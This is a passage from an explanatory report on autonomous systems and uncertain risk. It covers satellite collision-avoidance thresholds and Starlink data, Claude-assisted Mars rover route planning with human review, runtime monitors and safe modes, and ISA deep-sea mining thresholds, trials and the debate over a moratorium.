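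Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how often dilution would hide a real collision. They used a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which NASA's conjunction team treated an event as high risk. When two satellites are heading straight for each other, the calculated collision probability exceeds this threshold 91% of the time if σ is 10 times their combined radius, and 65% of the time if σ is 20 times the radius. Above about 34 times the radius it never does, because even a predicted miss distance of zero gives too low a probability. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an error of 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

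Balch and colleagues blame the use of probability to express ignorance. The satellites are either on a collision course or not, and poor tracking does not change which. But probabilities must add up to one, so whatever an analyst does not assign to "collision" goes to "no collision", and a lack of data is treated as confidence that the satellites are safe. They propose drawing a region around each object large enough to contain its true position with a chosen level of confidence, and moving the satellite whenever the two regions overlap. Worse data make the regions larger, so the satellite moves more often.

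The usual method is defensible because, if the error estimates are right, only five or six in a million encounters like the one with σ = 3,000 metres end in a collision, so it is reasonable to ignore any one of them. But an operator who ignores all of them will eventually have those collisions, without any of them having triggered the threshold. NASA allows operators to choose more cautious methods but considers a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a sustainable balance between safety and disruption to missions. It also tells operators to check the tracking data before acting, because a manoeuvre based on a wrong position can make a collision more likely.

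### Starlink's threshold and its results

SpaceX (2026) reports in its July filing to the FCC that Starlink satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. They also move if the predicted miss distance is too small. Between December 2025 and May 2026 they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres. The older generation averaged 36 per satellite per year and the newer one 46.

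The low threshold gives some protection against dilution. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres on a head-on course, the usual threshold cannot trigger a manoeuvre once σ exceeds about 700 metres, while SpaceX's can until σ reaches about 13 kilometres. But the low threshold also triggers many manoeuvres around objects that would have missed anyway. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and burning fuel to do it.

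By March 2026 no Starlink satellite had collided with anything, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX now has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit*. Hugh Lewis, an expert on space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, expects that to change because each manoeuvre still leaves a small risk of collision. He told Pultarova that this risk is about one in a million and that the fleet could make its millionth manoeuvre as early as June 2027. Over a million manoeuvres, that would mean one expected collision and about a 63% chance of at least one. Lewis's estimate seems high for a fleet that already manoeuvres when the risk of collision reaches 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre left exactly that much risk, the chance of at least one collision would still be about 26%.

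SpaceX's filing also lists 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. The company attributes three of them to an outage of the website that distributes the warnings, and the other 19 to late or inconsistent predictions of where the other object would be. Of those 19, twelve involved poor radar tracking, including five encounters with one dead spacecraft that has long booms. Another five involved newly launched payloads, and two involved other satellites that were manoeuvring.

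The company complains about the data it gets from other operators. Some upload no predicted paths, or upload them too late for screening. Others send physically impossible paths, such as one that would take a satellite in a stable circular orbit back into the atmosphere. Some understate their errors, so a dangerous approach can fall below even a very strict threshold. If the true σ in the example were 300 metres but the operator reported 30, the formula would give a probability of practically zero instead of 3.4 in 10,000.

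According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches over six months that occurred within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites Starlink encountered shared their flight paths. SpaceX supplies both the counts and the explanations, and it has an interest in the matter because it wants the FCC to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors that it has itself.

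### When both satellites can move

Debris stays on a predictable course apart from the effects of drag, but another working satellite may manoeuvre in response to the same warning. If two satellites are due to pass 60 metres apart and both automatic systems respond by climbing 500 metres, they will still pass 60 metres apart. The result is the same if each system is set to stay on course on the assumption that the other will move. NASA warns that two uncoordinated manoeuvres can put the satellites on a worse collision course than doing nothing. The operators therefore have to agree which satellite will move, and the other has to keep to its published path until the encounter is over.

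A fixed rule can settle in advance which satellite moves. Under a 2021 agreement, NASA keeps its satellites on their planned paths and relies on Starlink satellites to move. The passage quoted in SlashGear's *SpaceX Agrees To Shift Starlink Satellites If NASA Collision Looms* also covers faults in a Starlink satellite's guidance or propulsion, and under it NASA stays on course "unless otherwise informed by SpaceX". If NASA hears nothing, it therefore assumes that the Starlink satellite will move. When a thruster fails shortly before an encounter, the rule works only if SpaceX notices and tells NASA in time.

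In September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. This was the agency's first manoeuvre to avoid a satellite in a megaconstellation, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in SpaceX's alert system had kept the company from seeing that the risk had risen. ESA's staff could still step in because they were watching the same encounter.

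SpaceX now has an arrangement with some operators whose satellites cross the altitudes where Starlink works. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while an encounter is still far off, and responsibility passes to Starlink closer to the encounter. If the other satellite has not moved far enough, the Starlink satellite still has time to move as a backup, and the two never manoeuvre at once. Outside such arrangements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months.

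Satellites can also use a shared computer service to settle which of them is responsible for avoiding a collision. NASA tested this with Starling, a group of four small satellites. The operators of both fleets sent predicted paths to a screening service that SpaceX had built. When the service found a close approach, Starling formally accepted responsibility, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. The test shows that the method works between two willing partners, but the method does not help with operators who never submit a path.

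Newly launched satellites make collision avoidance particularly difficult. In December 2025 a satellite launched by a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites* reports that SpaceX blamed a lack of coordination, while the launch company, CAS Space, replied that it chooses its launch times to avoid known satellites. Both statements can be true, because the checks for a launch end before the new satellites enter the regular catalogue. SpaceX says this gap lasts from one day to several weeks.

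Under NASA's handbook, operators of satellite fleets that manoeuvre automatically should announce each manoeuvre before making it. The US military screens paths every eight hours, and a file that just misses one round may take up to 16 hours to be processed. The satellite should then carry out the manoeuvre as announced unless safety requires a change. Ground controllers must be able to pause or abort any manoeuvre, and to suspend automatic avoidance so that another operator can move its spacecraft.

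Some encounters leave no time for this. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes one from late 2025, when another satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Cameras on other Starlink satellites detected the change, and the threatened satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had needed human approval. The page promotes the company's own tracking system, but the claim is credible because five hours is too short for a 16-hour notice period.

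Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, accepts that people cannot approve every small correction but objects to software that fires a thruster whenever the collision probability exceeds a threshold, because this uses a measure of risk as permission to act. Two encounters with the same probability may need different responses if one involves a crewed spacecraft or old data. Oktenli proposes that a machine should have less authority as its data get worse, though it could still request new observations or carry out the safest response that people had approved for such cases.

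This is sensible where an unnecessary manoeuvre could surprise the operator of a nearby satellite. But because of dilution, a satellite with a simple threshold is already less likely to manoeuvre when its data are very poor, and staying on course may be more dangerous. The approved response would therefore have to allow some manoeuvres on weak evidence, such as a small one announced well ahead.

### Rovers and boundaries drawn on Earth

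A rover can usually stop and wait, so its on-board rules can be simpler. Perseverance steers itself between the waypoints that drivers send, using a system called AutoNav. The computer builds a height map of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images. The software lays many possible paths over the map and rejects those that would tilt the rover too far or scrape its underside on a rock. The rover then drives a short distance along the best remaining path towards the next waypoint and repeats the process.

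The drivers can also mark keep-out zones, which the software must treat as impassable whatever the cameras show. These zones let drivers use what they know from orbital images without directing every movement of the rover. The same zones could also keep a rover out of a special region.

A zone works only if the rover can locate itself accurately. Wheels slip in sand, so a position calculated from wheel turns becomes less accurate as the rover drives. The rover corrects it by comparing successive images. If its position could still be wrong by 2 metres when it reaches a zone, the drivers need to draw the boundary at least 2 metres outside the real hazard. They also need to know about hazards that a height map does not show, such as soft sand, which can look as flat as firm ground. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out.

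According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving before it planned the two drives of December 2025. Claude examined images from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised its draft. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL adds that Claude used slope data and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples before choosing the path.

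The engineers simulated the drive, as they do for every plan, and then reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. According to Anthropic, Claude had not seen the ground-level images, but JPL announced that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

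The correction shows that human review mattered because the drivers had another source of information. A simulation can test a route only against the terrain it contains, and a model that checks its own draft uses the same images it used to write that draft. Two successful drives also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. Anthropic says engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but the review will give less protection if drivers also spend less time examining the terrain.

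ScienceAlert notes that AutoNav still steered the rover after the plan reached Mars. If a waypoint had led towards a rock invisible from orbit, the rover could have gone around it or stopped.

### Safe modes and runtime monitors

A safe mode is a simple state that a spacecraft enters by itself when it detects a serious fault. Its software keeps comparing readings such as voltage, temperature and direction with fixed limits. A single bad reading may be an error, so the software usually acts only after several in a row. It may then try a local repair, such as switching to a spare sensor. If that fails, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It cancels its stored commands, turns off its instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun and an antenna towards Earth, and waits for engineers to find the cause.

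Designers use few functions in safe mode because each one could fail. They aim to keep the spacecraft functioning and in contact, but this does not necessarily protect its surroundings.

A runtime monitor intervenes earlier, while the machine is still working normally. It is a simple, well-tested program that oversees a more complex controller, which may plan routes with learned software that nobody can test in every situation. The monitor only has to check whether the machine could still stop before crossing a limit if it carried out its next action. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the action and hands control to a simple backup, such as braking.

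Suppose a seabed vehicle is travelling at 0.5 metres per second towards a protected area, and its monitor checks its position every two seconds. The vehicle may travel 1 metre before the next check and needs another 2.5 metres to brake. If its position could be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must take control 8.5 metres from the boundary. If the error grows to 20 metres, that distance becomes 23.5 metres. Adding the position error to the safety margin makes the vehicle stop earlier when its data are worse, whereas a collision probability can fall as the data get worse. Balch and colleagues propose a similar margin for satellites.

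The monitor can protect only what it measures. If it checks only position, it will keep the vehicle out of the protected area but won't stop it from crushing a sponge just outside. The monitor may also interrupt useful work if its margins are too wide, which gives operators a reason to narrow them. The monitor also needs a backup action that is safe in the situation where it takes over.

### When stopping is dangerous

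Stopping is often a good backup for a vehicle on the ground, though a rover with a warm power source might melt buried ice beneath it. A satellite in low orbit cannot stop, and if it ceases to manoeuvre, it keeps crossing the paths of other satellites at more than 7 kilometres per second. Thiele and colleagues calculated what would happen if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre and control its orientation. They divided low orbit into shells one kilometre thick, counted the objects in each, and treated them like gas molecules flying in random directions. In this model, the rate of close encounters depends on the objects' density, their relative speed, and how close they must pass to count.

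With the satellites in orbit in June 2025, the first possible collision would come after an average of 5.5 days, with a 17% chance of one within 24 hours. The average was 164 days in January 2018, before the large constellations. By 4 May 2026 it had fallen to 2.5 days, which implies a 33% chance within 24 hours.

For these figures, Thiele and colleagues counted any approach within 10 metres between satellites or rocket stages as a possible collision, although many such approaches would be misses. They chose that distance because a satellite with solar panels 30 metres across can hit another even when their centres are several metres apart. With smaller distances based on average satellite size, the 2025 figure rises to 23 days and the 2018 figure to 701. The choice of distance changes the result about fourfold, but the time falls roughly thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025 either way. Simulations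 with the satellites' actual orbits gave rates of close approaches within a factor of two of those from the simple calculation.

The danger is much smaller if only one satellite stops avoiding others. In the June 2025 calculation, possible collisions involving Starlink would occur about every six days, or 61 times a year. With roughly 8,000 satellites, this is about a 1% chance per satellite per year. That figure overstates the risk for a satellite that fails alone, because its neighbours can still move out of its way. A single failure is therefore tolerable and mainly a burden on other operators, but if thousands of satellites failed together, they would lose this protection.

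A solar storm could cause such a failure and also make tracking less accurate. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of the active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to offset the extra drag. Position errors can then reach several kilometres. With an error of 3 kilometres and a combined radius of 10 metres, the collision probability cannot exceed about 5.6 in a million, even for a head-on course. Satellites using the usual threshold would therefore not manoeuvre to avoid a collision when the positions of objects were least certain.

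SpaceX's filing gives recent examples of single failures. Starlink-11678 lost the ability to manoeuvre effectively on 3 June 2026 and re-entered the atmosphere 22 days later. Starlink-32445 failed on 14 June at about 460 kilometres, where the company expected drag to bring it down in 0.81 years. SpaceX suspects hardware faults in both and says it has removed the sensitive components from future designs. The company also retires satellites when their long-term reliability looks doubtful, so it can steer them down before they fail.

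Drag eventually removes a satellite that stops responding in a low orbit, but this takes months or years, and if the whole fleet failed, a collision could happen within days. Operators can reduce that risk by keeping collision avoidance running in safe mode for as long as power and fuel allow. They can also install new software on a few satellites at a time, so that a single bug cannot disable the whole fleet at once.

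## Deep-sea mining: permits when little is known about the damage

Nothing restores a mined seabed within a human lifetime, whereas air drag eventually clears a dead satellite from a low orbit. Polymetallic nodules grow only millimetres in a million years, and on a plain of soft mud they are the only hard surface for the sponges, corals and other animals that need one. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has to set the terms for mining nodules before anyone has run a commercial mine, using evidence from small trials, some of them decades old.

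### How a collector works and what it damages

A typical collector crawls across the seabed on tracks at a depth of 4,000 metres or more. Water jets or a rake loosen the nodules, and the machine separates them from most of the mud, which it ejects behind it. In a complete system, pumps or compressed air lift the nodules to a ship through a pipe called a riser. The crew separates out the ore and returns the dirty water to the sea through a second pipe.

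The collector destroys habitat by taking both the nodules and the top layer of sediment. In 2021 trials, a Belgian prototype called Patania II stripped off 4 to 8 centimetres of sediment, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Development of environmental threshold values* (2026), a draft report by an expert group. A commercial machine that cleared a path 10 metres wide at half a metre per second would strip about 0.4 square kilometres a day, or more than 100 square kilometres in a year with 250 working days.

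The ejected mud forms a plume that drifts away and settles elsewhere. Behind Patania II, the water held up to 260 milligrams of particles per litre, compared with a natural level of 0.03. Most of the mud soon sank, leaving a deposit more than 3 centimetres thick within the test area and as far as 100 metres outside it. The deposit was very faint beyond 2 kilometres, but a cloud of less than 1 milligram per litre travelled more than 4 kilometres. In 2022 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company, tested another collector. Its plume left deposits up to 5 centimetres thick beside the tracks and a detectable layer of 0.1 millimetres as far as 1 to 2 kilometres away.

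Both plumes settled much closer to the machine than models from the 1980s had predicted. But natural sediment builds up by only a few millimetres in a thousand years. At 3 millimetres, a 3-centimetre layer equals 10,000 years of natural sediment, and the 0.1-millimetre layer equals more than 30 years. The prototypes were also smaller than commercial machines and ran only briefly. The expert group did not assess the plume from the ship's waste water, because too little is known about its effects on life in midwater.

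The ships, the collector and the riser all make noise, and the riser may do so continuously along its whole length, from the surface to the seabed. Vibrations in the seabed died away within 400 metres of Patania II, but researchers know little about how noise affects invertebrates. Light from the lamps travels less far than sound, but no sunlight reaches the deep seabed, and many animals there have eyes so sensitive that a bright lamp can blind them permanently.

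### From an exploration contract to a mine

A company or state agency first needs an exploration contract, which requires sponsorship by an ISA member state. Contracts normally last 15 years and can be extended. The ISA has issued 31, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Besides mapping the ore, the contractor must study the animals, currents and sediment to establish a baseline.

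A short baseline study can give a badly wrong estimate of natural conditions. In South Korea's contract area, traps near the seabed caught an average of 19 milligrams of sinking particles per square metre per day from 2003 to 2007. In 2008, a year with a La Niña in the Pacific, they caught 59. A contractor who had measured only in 2008 would have set the natural level about three times too high and could later have mistaken mining sediment for natural variation. One version of the draft mining rules would require at least 15 years of monitoring data. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates called this infeasible in July 2026, while others insisted on a record long enough to show natural variability.

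Before testing a collector, a contractor has to submit an impact statement to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts at the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The ISA's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* describes the case of BGR, Germany's geological institute, which wants to test a collector in the third quarter of 2027. The commission sent BGR further questions and expects to finish its evaluation during the ISA's next annual session.

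The last step is an application to mine, with an impact statement and plans for monitoring and closure. The commission reviews it and makes a recommendation to the ISA's Council of 36 states. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the seabed regime, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to reject an application that the commission has endorsed. If the Council does not decide in time, the application counts as approved. By contrast, COSPAR's rule for icy worlds defaults to the strict category.

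Belgium, China and Germany are leading talks on adding two compulsory trials to this sequence. Test mining would take place at a reduced scale during exploration and provide data for the impact statement. Pilot mining would take place after the ISA had granted a mining contract but before commercial production. It would test the complete system and show how its effects combine.

One delegation objected that two trials would cost too much, and another thought a week or two of continuous operation would be enough. Many would waive the first trial for equipment that a contractor has already tested elsewhere. But a collector that works reliably in one place may do more damage in another. The plume from the Patania II collector, for example, travelled about 100 metres under its own momentum on flat ground and up to 500 metres down slopes steeper than 3 degrees.

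### No-mining areas and paired zones

The ISA draws up regional environmental management plans that cover many contracts at once. The plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where both recent collector tests took place, bans mining in 13 areas totalling almost 2 million square kilometres. Exploration contracts already occupied much of the zone's centre when the ISA chose the first nine areas, so it placed those nine around the edges, where depth and food supply can differ. A protected area preserves a species from the mined centre only if the species also lives in that area.

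Council members agreed in July 2026 that they should consider a mining application only if a regional plan exists for that area and type of mineral. They disagreed about what to do while a plan is under revision. One delegation wanted the ISA to consider any application after two years even without a plan, which would let a delay in planning remove the safeguard.

A contractor must also designate two kinds of zone within or near its own site for measuring damage. It mines in or near the impact reference zone and leaves the preservation reference zone alone. Suppose both zones start with 200 animals per square metre, and a year later the impact zone has 110 and the preservation zone has 180. The impact zone has lost 90, but 20 of those would probably have disappeared anyway, so the estimated effect of mining is a loss of 70 animals per square metre. Scientists call this a before-after-control-impact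 design.

The calculation fails if the plume reaches the preserved zone. If it killed another 20 animals per square metre there, the preserved zone would have 160 left, and the estimated effect of mining would fall from 70 to 50. Mining would look less harmful because its damage had spread further. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) makes the related legal point that plumes cross the boundaries of mining licences. Placing the zones far apart reduces the risk of the plume reaching the preserved zone but makes it more likely that the zones differ naturally. Observers at the July talks also asked how large the zones must be to sustain their populations, since nobody knows how far most deep-sea species range.

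### What researchers found at the test sites

In 1989 German scientists began an experiment called DISCOL in the Peru Basin, at a depth of about 4,150 metres. They towed an eight-metre-wide plough 78 times across a circle of about 11 square kilometres, burying the nodules instead of collecting them. Researchers who returned after 26 years could still see the furrows. Animals that feed on the mud were about as common in the ploughed strips as elsewhere, but animals that filter food from the water were still scarcer there. Microbes were up to four times less active in the disturbed sediment, and microbiologists estimated that microbial functions would need more than 50 years to recover.

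Unlike DISCOL, a machine tested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in March 1979 removed nodules. The 14-metre machine spent four days raking them up and carrying them by conveyor belt to a crusher, according to Innovation News Network's *New study reveals the impact of deep sea mining on marine ecosystems*. A British-led team examined the site in 2023 with a robot submersible. In *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, Jones, Arias and colleagues (2025) found that some animals had begun to return, including small, mobile ones that live on the sediment, but many groups were still depleted. Jones told Oceanographic Magazine, in *Deep sea mining*, that the tracks looked much as they did when the machine made them, with two large furrows and a strip eight metres wide without nodules.

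The team found little lasting effect where only the plume had settled. This is encouraging, but the machine ran for just four days, and nobody knows how many nodules it took. Animals could also recolonise an eight-metre strip from both sides, but they would have to travel much further to recolonise a mined field several kilometres wide.

Other experiments in the 1990s stirred up sediment and let it settle about 1,000 times faster than it does naturally. Researchers monitored two of the sites for more than 20 years. The number of animals returned to its original level, but the number of species did not. A regulator who judged recovery by the total number of animals would have declared these sites healthy too soon.

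The 2022 NORI test gives the best evidence about a modern machine because scientists had sampled the site for two years beforehand. The collector picked up about 3,000 tonnes of nodules. Stewart and colleagues, who published their results in December 2025, identified 788 species among 4,350 animals longer than 0.3 millimetres, most of them living in the mud. Two months after the test, the tracks had 37% fewer animals and 32% fewer species than expected from comparison with unmined seabed. The Metals Company, which funded the research, said the harm was limited to the mined area. The number of animals had not changed where the plume had settled, but the balance between common and rare species had shifted and biodiversity had fallen.

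First results from the Patania II site show more harm outside the tracks. Larger animals were scarcer within 200 metres of the mined area, under 0.5 to 3 centimetres of sediment. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. In shallow water, some animals that live in the mud can dig out from under more than 10 centimetres of sediment, while those on the surface often cannot escape from more than 1 centimetre. A survey of animals in the mud can therefore miss harm to the sponges above them. Two months is also too short to detect a failure to breed.

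### The stranding of Patania II

The Patania II trials also showed that a well-prepared test can go wrong. The collector weighed about 25 tonnes and hung from a cable roughly 5 kilometres long, which supplied power and carried data. In April 2021, at the end of its last dive in the Belgian contract area, the cable came loose and left the collector on the seabed at about 4,500 metres. Its owner, Global Sea Mineral Resources, reattached a line and recovered the collector within days. The trials then continued in the German area.

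Stopping was safe in the short term, because a motionless collector raises no plume. But Patania II could not surface by itself. If the recovery had failed, the company would have left 25 tonnes of equipment, and any fluids inside, in the habitat it was studying. The experts working on the ISA's toxicity thresholds left out hydraulic oil because they expected spills and breakages to be rare. Even without a leak, the stranding of Patania II casts doubt on that expectation, because it was one of only two recent collectors whose tests the experts used. A regulator could require a recovery plan, a second lifting point and biodegradable oil before any dive.

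### "Harmful effects" and the search for thresholds

In March 2025 the ISA Council agreed that the draft mining rules should aim to prevent "harmful effects" instead of "serious harm", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). The new wording matches the Law of the Sea Convention's general duty to protect the marine environment. It also covers more, since a decline in breeding could count as a harmful effect long before anyone could prove serious harm. But the convention still uses "serious harm" as the test for two of the ISA's strongest powers, refusing an application and issuing an emergency order to stop. The change therefore tightens contractors' ordinary duties more than it widens the ISA's power to intervene.

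Neither phrase contains a number. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative (DOSI), a network of scientists and other specialists, argues that without defined thresholds nobody can detect harm early or show that it is serious. In November 2022, the Council ordered binding thresholds for toxicity, for turbidity and settling sediment, and for noise and light. They must include early warning levels and the maximum acceptable harm. The resulting expert report proposes a method but no binding values. It was open for comment until 2 November 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Development of Environmental Threshold Values*.

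The method divides the surroundings of a mine into three zones. In the innermost zone, damage is severe and possibly irreversible. In the middle zone, damage is clear but probably reversible. In the outermost zone, conditions change but stay within natural limits. To draw the boundaries, scientists need to know how much harm each pressure causes at different levels.

For turbidity, the ISA's experts combined 16 papers and data sets on deep-sea corals and sponges. They fitted a curve relating sediment concentration to the share of animals that showed some effect, from poorer feeding to death. The share was 5% at 6 milligrams per litre and 50% at 53. The middle zone could run from 53 milligrams per litre at its inner edge to 6 at its outer edge. The water outside NORI's test area, usually below 1 milligram per litre, would then be in the outermost zone.

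The group decided that the data were too limited to use even as interim values. The data covered only corals and sponges, and the laboratory exposures did not match the duration and pattern of real mining. Animals were more sensitive to long exposures than to short ones, and to repeated pulses than to a steady concentration. A 2026 review by Wang and other marine scientists, which the report cites, classifies any concentration above 10 milligrams per litre as severe. Harm at 20 milligrams per litre would therefore be severe under the review's scheme but moderate under the other. Some sensors cannot detect the natural concentration, so a contractor using them could not confirm that the water had returned to normal.

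The experts on toxicity disagreed about where to start. Some wanted to use existing water quality guidelines, which aim to protect 95% or 99% of species but come from coastal waters. Others preferred a formula based on local measurements:

threshold = mean + n × standard deviation

The formula sets the threshold at n standard deviations above a metal's average natural concentration. If the average is 10 units and the standard deviation is 2, setting n at 3 gives a threshold of 16. The formula uses local data, but there is not yet a scientific basis for choosing n. It also measures only how unusual a concentration is, and an unusual concentration may be harmless. In Patania II's plume, dissolved iron, manganese and cobalt rose to as much as four or five times their background levels, and nobody knows whether this affects the animals.

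The group recommends existing noise guidelines for marine mammals and fish, but there are none for invertebrates. No threshold exists for light in the deep sea, so the group suggests operating rules such as dimmer lamps, red light where possible and shorter exposure.

### Turning a threshold into an order to stop

Even an automatic response to a threshold can come too late. Suppose the rules required a contractor to slow down at 3 milligrams per litre and stop at 6, measured 2 kilometres from the collector. The plume would take 11 hours to reach the sensor in a current of 5 centimetres per second. By then, the machine in the earlier example would have cleared another 0.2 square kilometres, and the mud already in the water would keep spreading. An early warning level has to be low enough to allow for this delay.

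ISA members have not agreed on who could order a halt. In July 2026 one delegate stressed that the power to issue emergency orders belongs to the Council, which meets for only a few weeks a year. Others suggested giving that power to a rotating group of Council members or the Secretary-General, or letting a compliance committee take temporary measures. Any of them could take days to respond, whereas the contractor's software could slow the collector at once if the permit required it. Automatic steps that the ISA had approved in advance would be the easiest way to meet the African members' request for mandatory responses.

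Members also disagree about how much the rules should prescribe. Under an outcome-based rule, the ISA sets the required result, such as a maximum concentration at a certain distance, and lets the contractor decide how to achieve it. Eden Charles, interim head of the ISA's planned mining arm, says this approach encourages innovation. The African members answer that it should not replace minimum requirements and mandatory safeguards where the marine environment needs them.

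Outcome-based rules work well when a regulator can define and measure the outcome. An engineer might then find a better way to reduce the plume than a rule would have specified. Without agreed thresholds, however, almost anything a contractor did could count as compliance. Until those thresholds exist, fixed requirements such as a tested collector, a minimum distance from protected areas and a baseline of several years are easier to enforce, even though some may prove unnecessary.

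### Learning while mining

Regulators often respond to uncertainty with adaptive management: they permit a limited activity, monitor its effects and adjust the conditions as knowledge improves. Tonga wants the ISA to develop its threshold values this way, and the expert group expects to revise its method as data arrive from real operations. Adaptive management makes sense for noise, lamps and the height at which a collector ejects mud, because an operator can change them during a dive and researchers can measure some of the results quickly.

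Adaptive management works much less well for the loss of nodules, since a regulator who learns that clearing them was a mistake cannot put them back. Delayed harm is a similar problem. If a mine clears 100 square kilometres a year and its effect on breeding becomes clear only after ten years, the regulator will be changing the rules for the next site after 1,000 square kilometres have been cleared. The ISA's experts recommend basing the first toxicity thresholds on deaths, because slower growth or reproduction takes longer to appear and is harder to separate from natural cycles. Such thresholds are practical, but they leave out the effects that regulators using adaptive management are most likely to notice too late.

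The review clause in the draft rules has the same weakness. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2026* (2026), delegates could not agree whether the first review should come five years after the first mining contract or five years after commercial production begins. One proposal would require a review within ten years of the rules' adoption in any case. A company that has spent the years before a review building ships and collectors will also resist new conditions.

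Regulators can reduce this problem by limiting how much a contractor may mine before monitoring results are available. The first permit could cover a few square kilometres, for example, with expansion allowed only after several years of sampling in paired zones. The contractor would have to show that the damage had stayed within the limits, so the ISA would not have to prove harm to stop a mine already at full scale. But the delay might make mining unprofitable, and a small site might recover faster than a large one.

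### Machines that pick nodules one at a time

Another way to limit the damage is to change the machine. Impossible Metals says its Eureka vehicles hover above the seabed, use cameras to avoid nodules with visible life, and pick up nodules one at a time with robotic arms. A hovering machine should disturb less sediment than one that crawls and scoops, though its thrusters and arms can still stir up mud. The independent measurements from the Patania II and NORI sites cannot confirm the company's claim, because both collectors ran on tracks.

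A company's results could look very different depending on how it reports them. Suppose one nodule in ten carries a visible animal and the software recognises 95% of those animals. If the vehicle inspects a million nodules and takes all that look bare, it will collect 900,000 bare nodules and 5,000 occupied ones. The company could truthfully announce that more than 99% of the nodules it collected had no visible animals, even though it had taken the homes of at least 5,000 animals. Any limit on missed animals would therefore have to cover their total number as well as their share, as with debris limits for a satellite fleet.

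Most of the animals that Stewart and colleagues counted were a few millimetres long or less and lived in the mud, so even perfect detection of animals on nodules would not protect them. The next generation of sponges and corals can also settle on bare nodules, and a machine that takes every bare nodule removes that habitat. The rules would have to require the machine to leave a certain share of bare nodules.

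Independent scientists could test Impossible Metals' claim by inspecting the collected nodules for animals that the software missed, measuring the plume, and sampling paired zones before the dive and for years afterwards. A video of a robot lifting a nodule cleanly shows only that the arm works. The company has applied to the ISA for an exploration contract with Bahrain's sponsorship, and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition has urged members to reject the application.

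### The cases for waiting and for proceeding

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. James Michel, a former president of Seychelles, calls a pause "not a rejection of progress, but a commitment to sound science". The July meetings did not agree on a pause, but Michel (2026), in *Kingston’s Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean*, still sees grounds for hope. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reported that some nations were pressing for a ban before the UN climate summit.

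The main scientific argument for waiting is that the damage would be irreversible. The ISA could wait ten years and still permit mining of the same nodules, but it could not bring back the habitat if it permitted mining now and the damage proved unacceptable. This is a strong reason to delay, but waiting would hurt countries that hope for revenue and manufacturers that need nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

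Supporters of seabed mining argue that it could replace some mining on land, which also destroys habitats. How much it would replace depends on prices and demand. The campaign group Oceans North told the Council that, according to one economic model, producers on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the ISA would earn. If the model is right, seabed mining would displace some mining on land, but partly at the expense of developing countries that depend on land-based mines.

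China argues that adopting the ISA's rules soon is the best response to states that might mine without the ISA's permission. This concern has grown since the United States, which is outside the convention, began its own licensing process. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) reports that the United States auctioned its first commercial leases in November. Neither a pause among ISA members nor weak rules adopted in a hurry would bind the United States, but the weak rules would also permit everyone else to cause damage.

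The value of a pause depends largely on whether it would produce the missing knowledge. Contractors pay for much of the research, and the ISA's commission found that many were spending far less than planned, which the contractors blamed on the lack of mining rules. A long pause could therefore reduce the data collected unless governments paid for expeditions. Permitting mining would bring in data, but some of it would describe irreversible damage. Controlled trials with long follow-up are a compromise, though they cannot reproduce the effects of a mine that runs for decades.

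Both sides also need a test for when the science is good enough. In July 2026 Vanuatu asked the ISA's members to identify the most important gaps in the evidence and a way to judge whether it is adequate. Participants distinguished the "best available science", which may be very poor, from "sufficient scientific evidence", but reached no consensus. Without a standard, a pause could last indefinitely, and a regulator that wanted to proceed could approve a mine on whatever evidence it had.

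## Checking compliance where inspectors cannot go

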